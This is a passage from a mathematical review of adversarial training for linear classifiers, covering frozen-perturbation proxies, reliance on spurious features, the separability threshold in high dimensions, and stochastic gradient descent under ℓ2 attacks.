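In a linear model the worst perturbation has a closed form, but it depends on the weights, so it can change during training. The two-stage proxy removes that dependence by attacking the clean classifier once and keeping the perturbed data. Each stage is then standard training on a fixed dataset, which is much easier to analyse.

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, used this proxy to study when the perturbations in adversarial training increase a classifier's reliance on spurious features. These features go with the label in the training data but do not determine it, and classifiers often rely on them. In Waterbirds, a benchmark that pastes photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, 95% of the training images show a land bird on land or a water bird on water. A classifier can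 score well on such data by using the background, and then fail on a duck in a forest.

### The data and the two stages

The data model comes from Wang and Wang (2024), in *On the Effect of Key Factors in Spurious Correlation*. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and each input has two parts:

- The core feature $z_1$ is Gaussian with mean $y\mu_1$ and covariance $\Sigma_1$, so it always carries the right signal.
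- The spurious feature $z_2$ is Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma_2$. Its mean is $y\mu_2$ with probability $\zeta$ and $-y\mu_2$ otherwise.

The number $\zeta$ is the strength of the correlation. At $\zeta=0.5$ the spurious feature gives no information about the label, and at $\zeta=1$ it predicts the label as reliably as the core feature does. The separability of feature $n$ is $m_n=\mu_n^\top\Sigma_n^{-1}\mu_n$, which is large when the feature's two clusters lie far apart relative to their spread.

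Separability matters a great deal even without an adversary. Wang and Wang give an example with $\zeta=0.999$ in training and $0.5$ at test time. The best linear classifier for the training data scores 52.8% at test time when separability is 2 for the core feature and 5 for the spurious one, and 97.0% when these values are swapped.

The proxy then works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier $w_0$ on the clean data.
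2. Shift every example by $-\epsilon y\Delta$, where $\Delta=\mathrm{sgn}(w_0)$ for an $\ell_\infty$ adversary and $\Delta=w_0/\|w_0\|_2$ for an $\ell_2$ adversary.
3. Train another linear classifier $w_1$ on the shifted data, without ever recomputing the shift.
4. Compare the accuracy of $w_0$ and $w_1$ on clean test data with $\zeta=0.5$.

The last step measures accuracy after the correlation has gone, which the paper calls distribution robustness. This differs from robust accuracy because the test data are not attacked. To make the two norms comparable, Wang and colleagues multiply the $\ell_2$ budget by $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions.

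### The equation for the retrained classifier

For Gaussian clusters, the most accurate linear classifier on the shifted data satisfies an equation with one unknown. Consider what happens when the decision boundary moves slightly. Only examples close to the boundary change sides, so each group of examples affects the best position in proportion to how many of its members lie there. Let $\gamma_+$ be the relative density at the boundary of the majority group, whose spurious feature agrees with the label, and $\gamma_-$ that of the minority group. Define

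$$c=\frac{\zeta\gamma_+-(1-\zeta)\gamma_-}{\zeta\gamma_++(1-\zeta)\gamma_-}.$$

If $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are the parts of $\Delta$ that act on the two features, the best classifier is, up to scale,

$$w_1=\big[\Sigma_1^{-1}(\mu_1-\epsilon\delta_1),\ \ \Sigma_2^{-1}(c\mu_2-\epsilon\delta_2)\big].$$

The densities themselves depend on where the boundary lies, and hence on $c$, so $c$ appears on both sides. Substituting the Gaussian formulas gives the fixed-point equation

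$$c=\tanh\Big(\tfrac12\ln\frac{\zeta}{1-\zeta}-\phi(c)\Big),$$

$$\phi(c)=\frac{(m_1-2\epsilon n_1-c\epsilon n_2+\epsilon^2n_3)(cm_2-\epsilon n_2)}{m_1+c^2m_2-2\epsilon n_1-2c\epsilon n_2+\epsilon^2n_3},$$

with $n_1=\mu_1^\top\Sigma_1^{-1}\delta_1$, $n_2=\mu_2^\top\Sigma_2^{-1}\delta_2$ and $n_3=\Delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\Delta$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of both features together. (The paper's final line for $\phi$ prints the clean classifier's coefficient in two places where its own derivation has $c$.) Setting $\epsilon=0$ gives the equation for the clean classifier, whose solution the paper writes as $\tau$. Wang and Wang proved that this solution is unique and increases with $\zeta$ as long as $m_2<m_1+4\sqrt{m_1+1}+4$. If the spurious feature is more separable than that and $\zeta$ is close to 1, several classifiers can be optimal, and the proxy's outcome may then depend on which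 of them the adversary attacks.

The accuracy of $w_1$ on clean examples from one group is

$$\frac12\left[1+\mathrm{erf}\left(\frac{m_1\pm cm_2-\epsilon n_1\mp\epsilon n_2}{\sqrt{2(m_1+c^2m_2-2\epsilon n_1-2c\epsilon n_2+\epsilon^2n_3)}}\right)\right],$$

with the upper signs for the majority group and the lower signs for the minority. This follows the normalisation in the paper's appendix. The version in its main text omits the factor of one half on the error function, which would allow accuracies of up to 150%. On a balanced test set the accuracy is the average over the two groups.

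### When perturbations reduce reliance on the spurious feature

Earlier work had found that adversarial training mostly makes spurious reliance worse. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, studied linear regression on Gaussian inputs, with an exact adversary and no freezing. The target depends only on the core features, but other features correlate with those. If $\sigma_\theta$ is the standard deviation of the residual for weights $\theta$, the expected robust loss is

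$$\sigma_\theta^2+2\sqrt{2/\pi}\;\epsilon\|\theta\|_*\sigma_\theta+\epsilon^2\|\theta\|_*^2,$$

which is the penalised form of adversarial regression with the average residual worked out for Gaussian noise. The dual norm $\|\theta\|_*$ determines whether spreading the weights pays. Splitting a weight of 1 equally between two features leaves the $\ell_1$ norm at 1 but cuts the $\ell_2$ norm to 0.71 and the $\ell_\infty$ norm to 0.5. A model under $\ell_2$ or $\ell_1$ attack therefore gains by moving some weight onto spurious features, because the attacker then has to divide its budget. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker can perturb every feature fully at no extra cost, so this gain disappears.

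Moayeri and colleagues minimised this loss for two core and three spurious features. Under $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks, the share of squared weight on the spurious features rose with the budget. Under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, it rose only after they scaled up the spurious features, which reduces the relative effect of a fixed-size perturbation on those features.

Moayeri and colleagues found a similar difference between norms in 20 adversarially trained image networks. One test measured how much accuracy fell when an image's background came from a random class rather than from another image of the same class. The drop was larger than in networks with ordinary training for nine of the ten $\ell_2$-trained networks and five of the ten $\ell_\infty$-trained ones. On Waterbirds, the counts were ten and six. They conclude that robustness to attacks trades off against robustness to changes in the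 data.

Wang and colleagues found a larger set of exceptions. They solved the fixed-point equation for identity covariance, feature means between 0.5 and 3, and $\epsilon=0.01$, and plotted the change in balanced test accuracy. When the correlation is moderate, $\ell_\infty$ perturbations *improve* that accuracy over a broad range of separabilities. When the correlation is strong, they improve it only if the core feature is more separable than the spurious feature; if the spurious feature is more separable, both $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ perturbations reduce it.

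The effects at $\epsilon=0.01$ are tiny, so the table gives three numerical cases that show the pattern more clearly. Each value is the spurious weight divided by the core weight, for one-dimensional features with unit variance, an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1 and the matching $\ell_2$ budget of 0.14. We computed the values for this reference by solving the equation.

| Core mean | Spurious mean | $\zeta$ | Clean | After $\ell_\infty$ attack | After $\ell_2$ attack |
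|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.26 | 1.27 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.082 | 0.068 | 0.092 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

In the top row, the $\ell_\infty$ attack lowers balanced test accuracy from 63.0% to 57.9%. In the other rows, it raises accuracy at this budget, but by less than a quarter of a percentage point.

The average signals of the two features explain most of this. Averaged over both groups, the spurious feature has mean $(2\zeta-1)\mu_2$ in the direction of the label, because the minority group cancels part of it. The $\ell_\infty$ attack subtracts the same amount from every feature, as in soft thresholding, so it removes a larger share of the smaller average. In the top row, the averages are 1 for the core feature and 1.8 for the spurious one. A shift of 0.1 therefore removes 10% of the core signal but under 6% of the spurious signal. With $\zeta=0.6$,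 the spurious average is 0.4, and the same shift removes 25% of it. Comparing averages is only a rough guide to the retrained weights, and it can give the wrong sign when the two averages are close.

An $\ell_2$ attack subtracts from each feature in proportion to its weight in the clean classifier. That classifier gives the spurious feature less weight than its average would justify ($\tau<2\zeta-1$), so the attack removes a smaller share of the spurious signal than of the core signal. Reliance on the spurious feature then rises in all three cases.

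Wang and colleagues identify separability as the factor that decides between harm and benefit, but with identity covariance they cannot distinguish it from scale, the factor in Moayeri and colleagues' account. Suppose we multiply the spurious feature in the bottom row of the table by 10, so that its mean and standard deviation are both 10. Its separability is still 1 and the clean classifier makes the same predictions, but a shift of 0.1 is now negligible relative to the feature's scale. If we solve the equation again, measuring weights per standard deviation, reliance rises from 0.35 to 0.36 under the $\ell_\infty$ attack instead of falling to 0.33. Separability alone therefore does not determine the direction of the effect. The newer paper's clearest contribution is the role of $\zeta$, since a moderate correlation can reverse the effect even when the spurious feature is the larger and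 more separable one.

### The comparison with per-step training

Wang and colleagues tested the proxy on synthetic data from the same model, with one dimension per feature. They trained linear classifiers for 10 epochs in each stage. For comparison, they ran standard adversarial training, with perturbations recomputed at each step, for 100 epochs. They plotted the change in balanced accuracy as heat maps over the two separabilities and compared them by eye. The theoretical, two-stage and per-step maps showed the same overall pattern. Some cells in the $\ell_2$ maps showed improvements that the theory does not predict. Wang and colleagues attributed these to noise because neighbouring cells did not show them.

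In terms of the levels of agreement set out earlier, this supports a match in qualitative trend for a linear model in two dimensions. The paper acknowledges that a full theory of adversarial training with repeated perturbation steps remains open, that separability is hard to measure in real data, and that its experiments are mainly synthetic. How far the agreement extends depends on when freezing the adversary changes the result.

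### When freezing changes nothing

A short argument gives a condition for exact agreement. It is this reference's own derivation, and it applies to any model and any loss. Let $\delta_0$ be the frozen perturbations, and define the frozen loss and the adversarial loss as

$$F(w)=\mathbb{E}\,\ell(w;x+\delta_0,y),\qquad R(w)=\mathbb{E}\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ell(w;x+\delta,y).$$

The frozen perturbations are within the budget, so they can never do more damage than the worst ones, and $F(w)\le R(w)$ for every $w$. Suppose that $w_1$ minimises $F$, and that the frozen perturbations happen to be worst-case for $w_1$ as well, so that $F(w_1)=R(w_1)$. Then for every $w$,

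$$R(w)\ \ge\ F(w)\ \ge\ F(w_1)=R(w_1).$$

So $w_1$ also minimises the adversarial loss, and the proxy has solved the full problem. This condition, which is sufficient but not necessary, requires the frozen attack to be worst-case only for the clean classifier it came from and for the final one, however weak it is against the classifiers in between.

The same inequalities bound the error when the condition fails. The minimum of $R$ is at least $F(w_1)$, so the adversarial loss of $w_1$ exceeds the best possible value by at most $R(w_1)-F(w_1)$. To compute this bound, one attacks the retrained classifier afresh and subtracts its loss on the frozen data from its loss under the new attack. The result is exact for a linear model. For a neural network it is only an estimate, because gradient attacks can underestimate $R$ and training may not find the minimum of $F$.

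For a linear classifier under $\ell_\infty$ attack, the worst perturbation depends only on the signs of the weights, so freezing is harmless if every nonzero weight of $w_1$ has the same sign as in $w_0$. Under $\ell_2$ attack, the worst perturbation depends on the whole direction of the weights, so freezing is harmless if $w_1$ points the same way as $w_0$. This happens with two balanced Gaussian classes and identity covariance for budgets below $\|\mu\|_2$, but only because clean training, the proxy and full adversarial training all give the same direction.

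In the spurious-feature model with unit variances and one dimension per feature, the core weight keeps its sign if $\mu_1>\epsilon$, and the spurious weight does if $(2\zeta-1)\mu_2>\epsilon$. At $\epsilon=0.01$ and means of at least 0.5, both conditions hold whenever $\zeta$ is above 0.51. At this budget, the retrained classifier therefore solves the full $\ell_\infty$ problem over nearly the whole range. The heat maps for two-stage and per-step training should agree up to sampling noise and imperfect optimisation, so their agreement is little evidence of how the proxy behaves where it could fail.

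Under $\ell_2$, the proxy agrees only approximately with full training. In the top row of the table, the clean ratio is 0.89 and the proxy gives 1.27, while repeatedly recomputing the attack until the classifier stops changing gives 1.22. The proxy gets the direction of the change right but overstates its size by about 15%. The match improves quickly as the budget shrinks. A budget of size $\epsilon$ changes the weights by an amount proportional to $\epsilon$, which rotates the worst perturbation by a similar amount. Because the perturbation itself has size $\epsilon$, this rotation shifts the data by only order $\epsilon^2$. The proxy therefore differs from full training by order $\epsilon^2$, while the effect itself is of order $\epsilon$.

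### A budget larger than a feature's mean

The sign condition fails when the adversary can push a feature's mean past zero. Suppose two balanced Gaussian classes have means $\pm\mu$ with $\mu=(1,\,0.2)$ and identity covariance, and the $\ell_\infty$ budget is 0.5. The best clean classifier has weights $(1,\,0.2)$. Both weights are positive, so the attack subtracts 0.5 from both coordinates of the positive class and adds 0.5 to both for the negative class. This moves the positive class's mean to $(0.5,\,-0.3)$, and the retrained classifier uses those values as its weights. Full adversarial training instead gives weights $(0.5,\,0)$, the soft-thresholded mean.

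| Training | Weights | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | $(1,\,0.2)$ | 85% | 67% |
| Two-stage proxy | $(0.5,\,-0.3)$ | 77% | 53% |
| Full adversarial training | $(0.5,\,0)$ | 84% | 69% |

With the proxy's weights, the average margin under attack is $(0.44-0.40)/0.58 \approx 0.07$ standard deviations above zero, so accuracy is barely better than guessing. Here the proxy does worse than training without an adversary.

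The frozen attack moves each class in a direction that depends on its label, so it adds label information to the data. Before the attack, a positive second coordinate was weak evidence for the positive class. Afterwards it is somewhat stronger evidence for the negative class, and the retrained classifier learns this. The classifier is 72% accurate on the frozen data, but a fresh attack pushes the second coordinate the other way. The gap between 72% and 53% is the warning sign given by the bound above. Researchers who train image networks on fixed adversarial examples can look for the same effect.

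Repeating the two stages does not fix the problem. The weights $(0.5,\,-0.3)$ have signs $+$ and $-$, so a new attack on the original data subtracts 0.5 from the first coordinate of the positive class and adds 0.5 to the second. The mean becomes $(0.5,\,0.7)$, and so do the retrained weights. Both weights are positive, like the clean weights, so the next attack returns the mean to $(0.5,\,-0.3)$. The procedure then alternates between these two classifiers forever and never reaches $(0.5,\,0)$. The robust accuracy of $(0.5,\,0.7)$ is 52%, so stopping there does not help.

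### Non-convergence in the general game

This cycle is a small example of the non-convergence that Balcan and colleagues proved for alternating best responses. Their game uses an $\ell_\infty$ adversary and a linear support vector machine, which minimises the hinge loss $\max(0,\,1-yw^\top x)$ plus a penalty $\tfrac\lambda2\|w\|_2^2$. Each round is one attack followed by complete retraining, so the two-stage proxy for this model is a single round starting from the clean classifier.

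The features need not be Gaussian. They only have to be independent given the label, with means $y\mu_i$. Balcan and colleagues call a feature non-robust if $|\mu_i|\le\epsilon$, and prove that a positive weight on such a feature in one round is followed by a zero or negative weight in the next, and the other way round. The reason is the one in the example. The attack carries the mean across zero, or at least up to it, and the best weight has the sign of the perturbed mean. Consequently

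$$\|w^{(t+1)}-w^{(t)}\|_2^2\ \ge\ \sum_{|\mu_i|<\epsilon}\big(w_i^{(t)}\big)^2,$$

and the weights can settle down only if the weight on non-robust features shrinks to zero. Balcan and colleagues prove that it does not when one robust feature is right only with some probability $p$ and each of many others has a small mean, below $\epsilon/2$, provided that the number of weak features and the penalty $\lambda$ are large enough. Taken together, the weak features predict the label better than the robust one, so the classifier returns to them after every attack.

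At the game's equilibrium, by contrast, the classifier puts zero weight on all the non-robust features. The adversary shifts each robust feature by the full $\epsilon$, but shifts each non-robust feature only by that feature's own mean, which leaves the classifier nothing to learn from it. In the example above, the adversary shifts the first coordinate by 0.5 and the second by 0.2, leaving the mean at $(0.5,\,0)$. Because the second weight is zero, the size of the second shift doesn't affect the loss, so this attack is still worst-case. Freezing it would satisfy the agreement condition and give the right classifier. The proxy fails because it freezes the attack on the clean classifier instead, and that attack uses the whole budget on every feature the clean classifier relies on.

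Balcan and colleagues compared alternating training with direct minimisation of the robust loss, using the closed-form perturbation. Their synthetic data had one robust feature that was right 70% of the time and about 2,000 weak features with mean 0.01, and the perturbation budget was 0.02. Alternating training reached 100% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Direct minimisation reached 70% on both, the limit for the robust feature alone. For a linear classifier of the handwritten digits 0 and 1 with a budget of 64/255, robust accuracy after ten rounds was around 80% with direct minimisation and 20% with alternating training.

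A further test on the digits varied the number of gradient steps the classifier takes between attacks. With one step, alternating training was about as robust as direct minimisation. A second step lowered its robust accuracy by 10%, and a third lowered it by almost 20%. This is expected in a linear model. A single step follows the gradient of the true robust loss, and if it pushes a non-robust weight slightly past zero, the next attack pushes the weight back before it can grow. Taking several steps against the same outdated attack gives the classifier time to exploit it.

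Full adversarial training also takes one step per attack, whereas the two-stage proxy trains to completion against a stale attack. The non-convergence theorem therefore describes the proxy and its repetitions better than it describes full adversarial training. In a linear model, training to completion against a stale attack is safe only while the perturbation budget is too small to reverse the sign of any feature the classifier uses.

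## High-dimensional calculations checked by simulation

The formulas for Gaussian classes in the last two sections assume unlimited training data, so the classifier in effect knows the class means. When there are only about as many examples as parameters, the trained weights contain an error that does not average out. For a linear model, theorists can calculate that error by letting the number of examples $n$ and the dimension $d$ grow together while the ratio $\alpha=n/d$ stays fixed. In this limit, called the proportional regime, noisy training results converge to curves that can be computed without training a model and then compared with simulations.

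### Why a few numbers determine the robust error

The closed-form robust error for two Gaussian classes with means $\pm\mu$ carries over, with a small change, to any covariance $\Sigma$. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, write the corresponding robust accuracy as

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu^\top w-\epsilon\|w\|_*}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}}\right),$$

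where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. The $d$ weights enter only through three numbers: $\mu^\top w$, the dual norm $\|w\|_*$ and $w^\top\Sigma w$. Each is a sum over many coordinates, so it settles near a fixed value as $d$ grows, even though the individual weights remain random.

The simplest example is a classifier whose weights are the average of $y_ix_i$ over the training set. With identity covariance, the weights equal $\mu$ plus noise of variance $1/n$ in each coordinate. When $d$ is large, the squared length of the noise is therefore close to $d/n=1/\alpha$, and the noise is almost perpendicular to $\mu$. With $\|\mu\|_2=2$ and one example per dimension, the clean error is $\Phi(-4/\sqrt5)$, or 3.7%, compared with 2.3% for unlimited data. Under an $\ell_2$ attack with budget 1, the error is 21.5%, compared with 15.9% for unlimited data. Random variation around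 these values shrinks like $1/\sqrt d$.

Adversarially trained weights have no such formula, because they minimise a loss over the whole training set. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi use the convex Gaussian min-max theorem to replace the training problem, which contains a random $n\times d$ data matrix, with an easier problem that contains only random vectors and has the same limiting statistics. The easier problem reduces to a min-max problem over a few scalars. Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis (2020) use the same theorem in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* and arrive at eight scalars. Both calculations rely on the inner maximum having a closed form for linear models.

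The attack budget has to be scaled to the dimension. If the weights are spread over $d$ coordinates, their $\ell_1$ norm is about $\sqrt d$ times their $\ell_2$ norm, so a fixed $\ell_\infty$ budget would exceed every margin as $d$ grows. Taheri and colleagues shrink the $\ell_\infty$ budget like $1/\sqrt d$, while Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi set it to a fixed fraction $\epsilon_0$ of the size of $\mu$ in the attack norm. The resulting curves show the effect of a budget relative to the signal, so they do not translate directly into a number of pixel levels.

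### The separability threshold

Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi's main prediction concerns when a linear classifier can fit its training set perfectly under attack. They call such a training set robustly separable, and prove that there is a sharp threshold $\alpha_*$. With fewer than $\alpha_*$ examples per dimension, the data are robustly separable with probability approaching one. With more, that probability approaches zero. For $\ell_2$ attacks and identity covariance,

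$$\alpha_*=\left(\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\big((\epsilon_0\sqrt{1+\theta^2}-\theta)V+\sqrt{1+\theta^2}\,g\big)_+^2\Big]\right)^{-1},$$

where $V$ is the limit of $\|\mu\|_2$, $g$ is a standard normal variable and $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative values with zero. For $V=1$ the formula gives a threshold of about 3.7 examples per dimension without an adversary. If the budget is half of $\|\mu\|_2$, the threshold falls to about 1.5.

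As Li and colleagues found, the robust loss has a finite minimiser only when the data are not robustly separable. The effect of adversarial training on *clean* accuracy differs between the two regimes:

| Attack norm | Robustly separable data | Non-separable data |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ | no effect | improves clean accuracy |
| $\ell_\infty$ | lowers clean accuracy | improves it at first, then lowers it |

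The separability threshold explains why, with $\ell_\infty$ attacks and a fixed number of examples, clean accuracy falls, recovers, then falls again as the attack budget used in training rises. Raising the budget lowers the threshold, so a training set that is robustly separable at first eventually becomes non-separable, and the recovery occurs in the non-separable regime. Robust accuracy also changes direction, but Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi measure it with the same budget at test time as in training, so part of its decline is due to a stronger test attack rather than a worse classifier. They check the calculations by plotting simulated accuracies with the computed curves.

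Taheri and colleagues add a ridge penalty and a second data model, in which the label depends on a linear score of a centred Gaussian input. For the Gaussian classes, they simulated hinge-loss training in 200 dimensions, averaged 20 runs, and reported close agreement with the theory, which is encouraging because the theory assumes infinite dimension. In these experiments, clean and robust test errors both fell as $\alpha$ increased, with a second sharp drop just after the separability threshold. An earlier analysis of adversarial linear regression instead found double descent, in which the test error rises before falling again.

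### Robustness with plentiful data

With enough data, clean training can be as robust as adversarial training. For $\ell_2$ attacks and class means of length 1, Taheri and colleagues prove that as $\alpha$ grows, training with any budget between 0 and 1 reaches the lowest possible robust error against any test budget in that range. This includes a training budget of 0, which is clean training. The result is expected for balanced Gaussian classes with identity covariance because the clean and robust optima point in the same direction.

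*A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) traces this result to data that are too uniform. Its Block Feature Model draws inputs from a centred Gaussian and labels them with a noisy linear rule called the teacher. The coordinates are divided into blocks, each with its own variance, importance to the teacher and exposure to attack. The adversary used in training can distribute its budget across blocks differently from the adversary at test time. The paper calls a block useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if that correlation remains under attack.

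The robust error is the sum of the clean error and a boundary error, the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but an attacker can flip. Without label noise, the clean error is the angle between the trained and true weights, divided by $\pi$, with the angle measured in the geometry of the data covariance. Eight coupled equations determine this angle and the boundary error. The proof constructs a message-passing algorithm that converges to the trained weights, and the algorithm's statistics follow a low-dimensional recursion. In Tanner and colleagues' simulations with 1,000 dimensions, the simulated errors agreed well with the computed ones.

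With a single block, they prove that adversarial training changes the clean and robust errors by at most a constant divided by $\alpha$ once $\alpha$ is large. With two kinds of feature, the most accurate classifier and the most robust one can differ even with unlimited data. Suppose the label is the sign of $x_1+x_2$, where $x_1$ has standard deviation 2, $x_2$ has standard deviation 1, and an $\ell_2$ adversary has budget 0.5. The true rule, with weights $(1,1)$, has a clean error of zero and a robust error of 24.8%. Changing the weights to $(1,\,0.5)$ raises the clean error to 7.0% but lowers the robust error to 22.3%. Relying more on the high-variance feature spreads the inputs further from the decision boundary for a given length of $w$. If the two features had equal variance, changing the direction of $w$ would not spread the inputs any further, so moving away from the true rule could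 only increase the errors.

Tanner and colleagues then compare ways of distributing the training budget between two equally useful blocks, one of which is less robust. Moving protection towards the less robust block raises the clean error and lowers the boundary error. They prove that the total robust error falls if the test budget is small enough. Uniform protection performs well in their experiments because an equal perturbation already does more damage to the weaker features.

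If the attack mostly targets features that the teacher does not use, a large training budget removes the boundary error without reducing accuracy. When the attack targets features that matter for the label, lowering the boundary error reduces accuracy, and the single best training budget has to be found by validation.

The comparison with ridge regression also has limits in this model. With identical features and a ridge penalty tuned to minimise clean error, that error still depends on the training budget, so no choice of ridge penalty fully reproduces adversarial training in this classification problem. Ribeiro and colleagues proved their exact equivalence for regression under special conditions.

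### Choosing the penalty when data are scarce

With few training examples, an explicit penalty on the weights matters more, and the best penalty depends on the attack. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues, 2024) adds a penalty $\lambda\|w\|_r^r$ to the robust loss, where $r=2$ gives ridge and $r=1$ gives lasso. The inputs are Gaussian with identity covariance, the labels come from a linear teacher, and the attacks may use any $\ell_p$ norm with $p>1$.

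For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the lasso penalty ($r=1$) gives a lower robust error than the ridge penalty when the attack budget is large and examples are scarce, with $\lambda$ tuned separately for each. The advantage comes from the boundary error, which approaches zero as $\alpha$ does only when $r=1$. This is probably because the lasso produces sparse classifiers. A classifier with $k$ equal nonzero weights has an $\ell_1$ norm $\sqrt k$ times its $\ell_2$ norm, so an $\ell_\infty$ adversary has little effect on it when $k$ is much smaller than $d$.

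With one example per dimension, the best $r$ moves smoothly from 2 (ridge) towards 1 (lasso) as the budget increases, so at intermediate budgets a penalty between the two does better than either. Vilucchio and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the gap between robust training and test error. It contains a term proportional to $\epsilon$ times the largest dual norm that the penalty allows, which is a reason to penalise the dual norm directly. The bound holds for any data distribution but may be loose. The exact curves assume Gaussian data, and the paper compares them with simulations in 1,000 dimensions over ten random seeds.

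Vilucchio and colleagues cite earlier work in which running gradient descent for longer corresponds to a smaller penalty $\lambda$. On this reading, if the best $\lambda$ is positive, stopping early gives a better classifier than training to the end. The calculations address robust overfitting only through this correspondence, because they describe the solutions of training problems and not the path of a single training run.

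### Data that are not Gaussian

The evidence that these results extend beyond Gaussian inputs is mostly indirect. Vilucchio and colleagues cite universality results for high-dimensional linear estimation, which show that many input distributions give the same limiting errors as Gaussian ones. Taheri and colleagues report that their simulations suggest the same for sub-Gaussian inputs, whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's, but their proofs need Gaussian data. A linear score $w^\top x$ sums many small contributions, so it is often approximately Gaussian even when the inputs are not. This argument is weaker when a few coordinates dominate the score, as they may under a lasso penalty.

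Tanner and colleagues report behaviour similar to their two-block results on two sets of real images, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing). Uniform protection and protection in inverse proportion to each direction's variance both worked well on these images. These results support the qualitative trend but do not test the computed error values.

### The path of stochastic gradient descent

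The calculations so far describe a finished classifier, while *Homogenization of ℓ₂-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) also follows the training path. The model is trained by streaming stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses one new example at each step. Inputs come from a mixture of two Gaussian classes, and the prediction depends on the input $x$ only through $w^\top x$, as in least squares and logistic regression. At each step the adversary applies the exact worst-case $\ell_2$ perturbation, and the weights $w$ move by $\gamma/d$ times the negative gradient. Time is $t=k/d$ after $k$ steps, so any fixed stretch of time uses a number of examples proportional to the dimension $d$.

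Sabelli predicts the robust loss by tracking the weights $w$ along each eigenvector of the class covariances, which must all have the same eigenvectors. For each eigenvector, a system of ordinary differential equations (ODEs) tracks the square of $w$'s component and the products of that component with those of the true weights and the class means. Clean training needs a similar system, but with an adversary the equations also depend on the squared length of $w$, because the attack shifts each score by $\epsilon\|w\|_2$.

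The main theorem bounds the gap between SGD and this system over any fixed time interval. For every exponent $a<\tfrac12$, the gap in the robust loss, or in another suitable statistic, stays below a constant times $d^{-a}$ with probability approaching one as the dimension $d$ grows. The theorem requires the weights to remain bounded and to avoid points where the robust loss has no derivative, such as $w=0$. Of the levels of agreement described earlier, this is a match along the trajectory, but only for the chosen statistics. Sabelli's simulations of least squares and logistic regression show the robust loss of SGD concentrating around the ODE curve as the dimension increases.

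A companion equation describes the weights themselves. Sabelli calls it adversarial homogenized SGD. For least squares with one centred Gaussian class of covariance $K$, it is

$$dw_t=-\gamma\nabla R_\epsilon(w_t)\,dt+\gamma\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{d}R_\epsilon(w_t)K}\;dB_t,$$

where $R_\epsilon$ is the expected robust loss and $B_t$ is Brownian motion, a continuous random walk. The first term follows the gradient, and the second reproduces the noise from using one example at a time. The noise in any single coordinate vanishes as $d$ grows, but its squares add up over $d$ coordinates to an amount that does not. This is why $\gamma$ can stay fixed here, whereas the small-step approximations to SGD let the learning rate shrink to zero.

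### The effective learning rate and ridge penalty

For least squares, a short calculation shows what the adversary does to each update. It starts from the expected robust loss that Moayeri and colleagues minimised, here halved and with an $\ell_2$ attack:

$$R_\epsilon(w)=R(w)+c\,\epsilon\,\sigma\|w\|_2+\tfrac12\epsilon^2\|w\|_2^2.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the root-mean-square size of the residual, which is centred and Gaussian in this model, $R=\sigma^2/2$ is the clean loss, and $c=\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$ is the mean absolute value of a standard normal variable. Now let $\rho=\|w\|_2/\sigma$. The gradient of $\sigma$ is $\nabla R/\sigma$, and the gradient of $\|w\|_2$ is $w/\|w\|_2$, so

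$$\nabla R_\epsilon(w)=(1+c\,\epsilon\rho)\,\nabla R(w)+\Big(\epsilon^2+\frac{c\,\epsilon}{\rho}\Big)w.$$

The first factor multiplies the learning rate. Dividing the second coefficient by the first gives the strength of an effective ridge penalty,

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\epsilon^2+c\,\epsilon/\rho}{1+c\,\epsilon\rho}.$$

With $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\rho=2$, the effective learning rate is 16% higher than the nominal one. The second coefficient is about 0.050, and dividing it by 1.16 gives a ridge penalty of about 0.043. If training then reduces the residual until $\rho=20$, the effective learning rate is 2.6 times the nominal one and the penalty falls to about 0.005.

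Sabelli also compares adversarial training with ordinary SGD on ridge regression that uses these changing values. The average updates have the same form, but one part of the gradient noise contains $\epsilon^2\|w\|_2^2/2$ in adversarial training and $\epsilon^2\|w\|_2^2/\pi$ in the ridge version. Over a fixed period, the clean losses and squared weight norms of the two procedures differ by at most a constant times $\epsilon^2(\tfrac12-\tfrac1\pi)$, as long as those quantities stay within fixed positive bounds.

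### Why a constant learning rate does not reach the optimum

The simplest case has identity covariance, no label noise and true weights $w^*$ of length 1. The ODE system then needs only two quantities, $M=w^\top w^*$ and $S=\|w\|_2^2$. Writing $A$ and $B$ for the coefficients of $\nabla R$ and $w$ in the robust gradient,

$$\frac{dM}{dt}=\gamma\big[A(1-M)-BM\big],$$

$$\frac{dS}{dt}=2\gamma\big[A(M-S)-BS\big]+2\gamma^2R_\epsilon.$$

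The last term comes from the gradient noise. In clean training without label noise, the residuals are zero at $w^*$, so the gradient noise is too, and any constant $\gamma$ below 2 brings the weights steadily closer to $w^*$. Under attack, even a perfectly fitted example has a residual of size $\epsilon\|w\|_2$. The noise therefore persists at the optimum, and any constant $\gamma$ pushes the weights away once they get close enough. Sabelli proves the general version for a single centred class, showing that no constant learning rate guarantees that SGD always moves towards the minimiser of the robust loss. This obstacle is not unique to adversarial training, since label noise has the same effect in ordinary least squares.

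Where SGD settles depends on $\rho$. If $\rho$ converges, Sabelli shows that the component of $w$ along each eigenvector approaches that of a ridge solution,

$$w_\infty=(K+\lambda_\infty I)^{-1}Kw^*,$$

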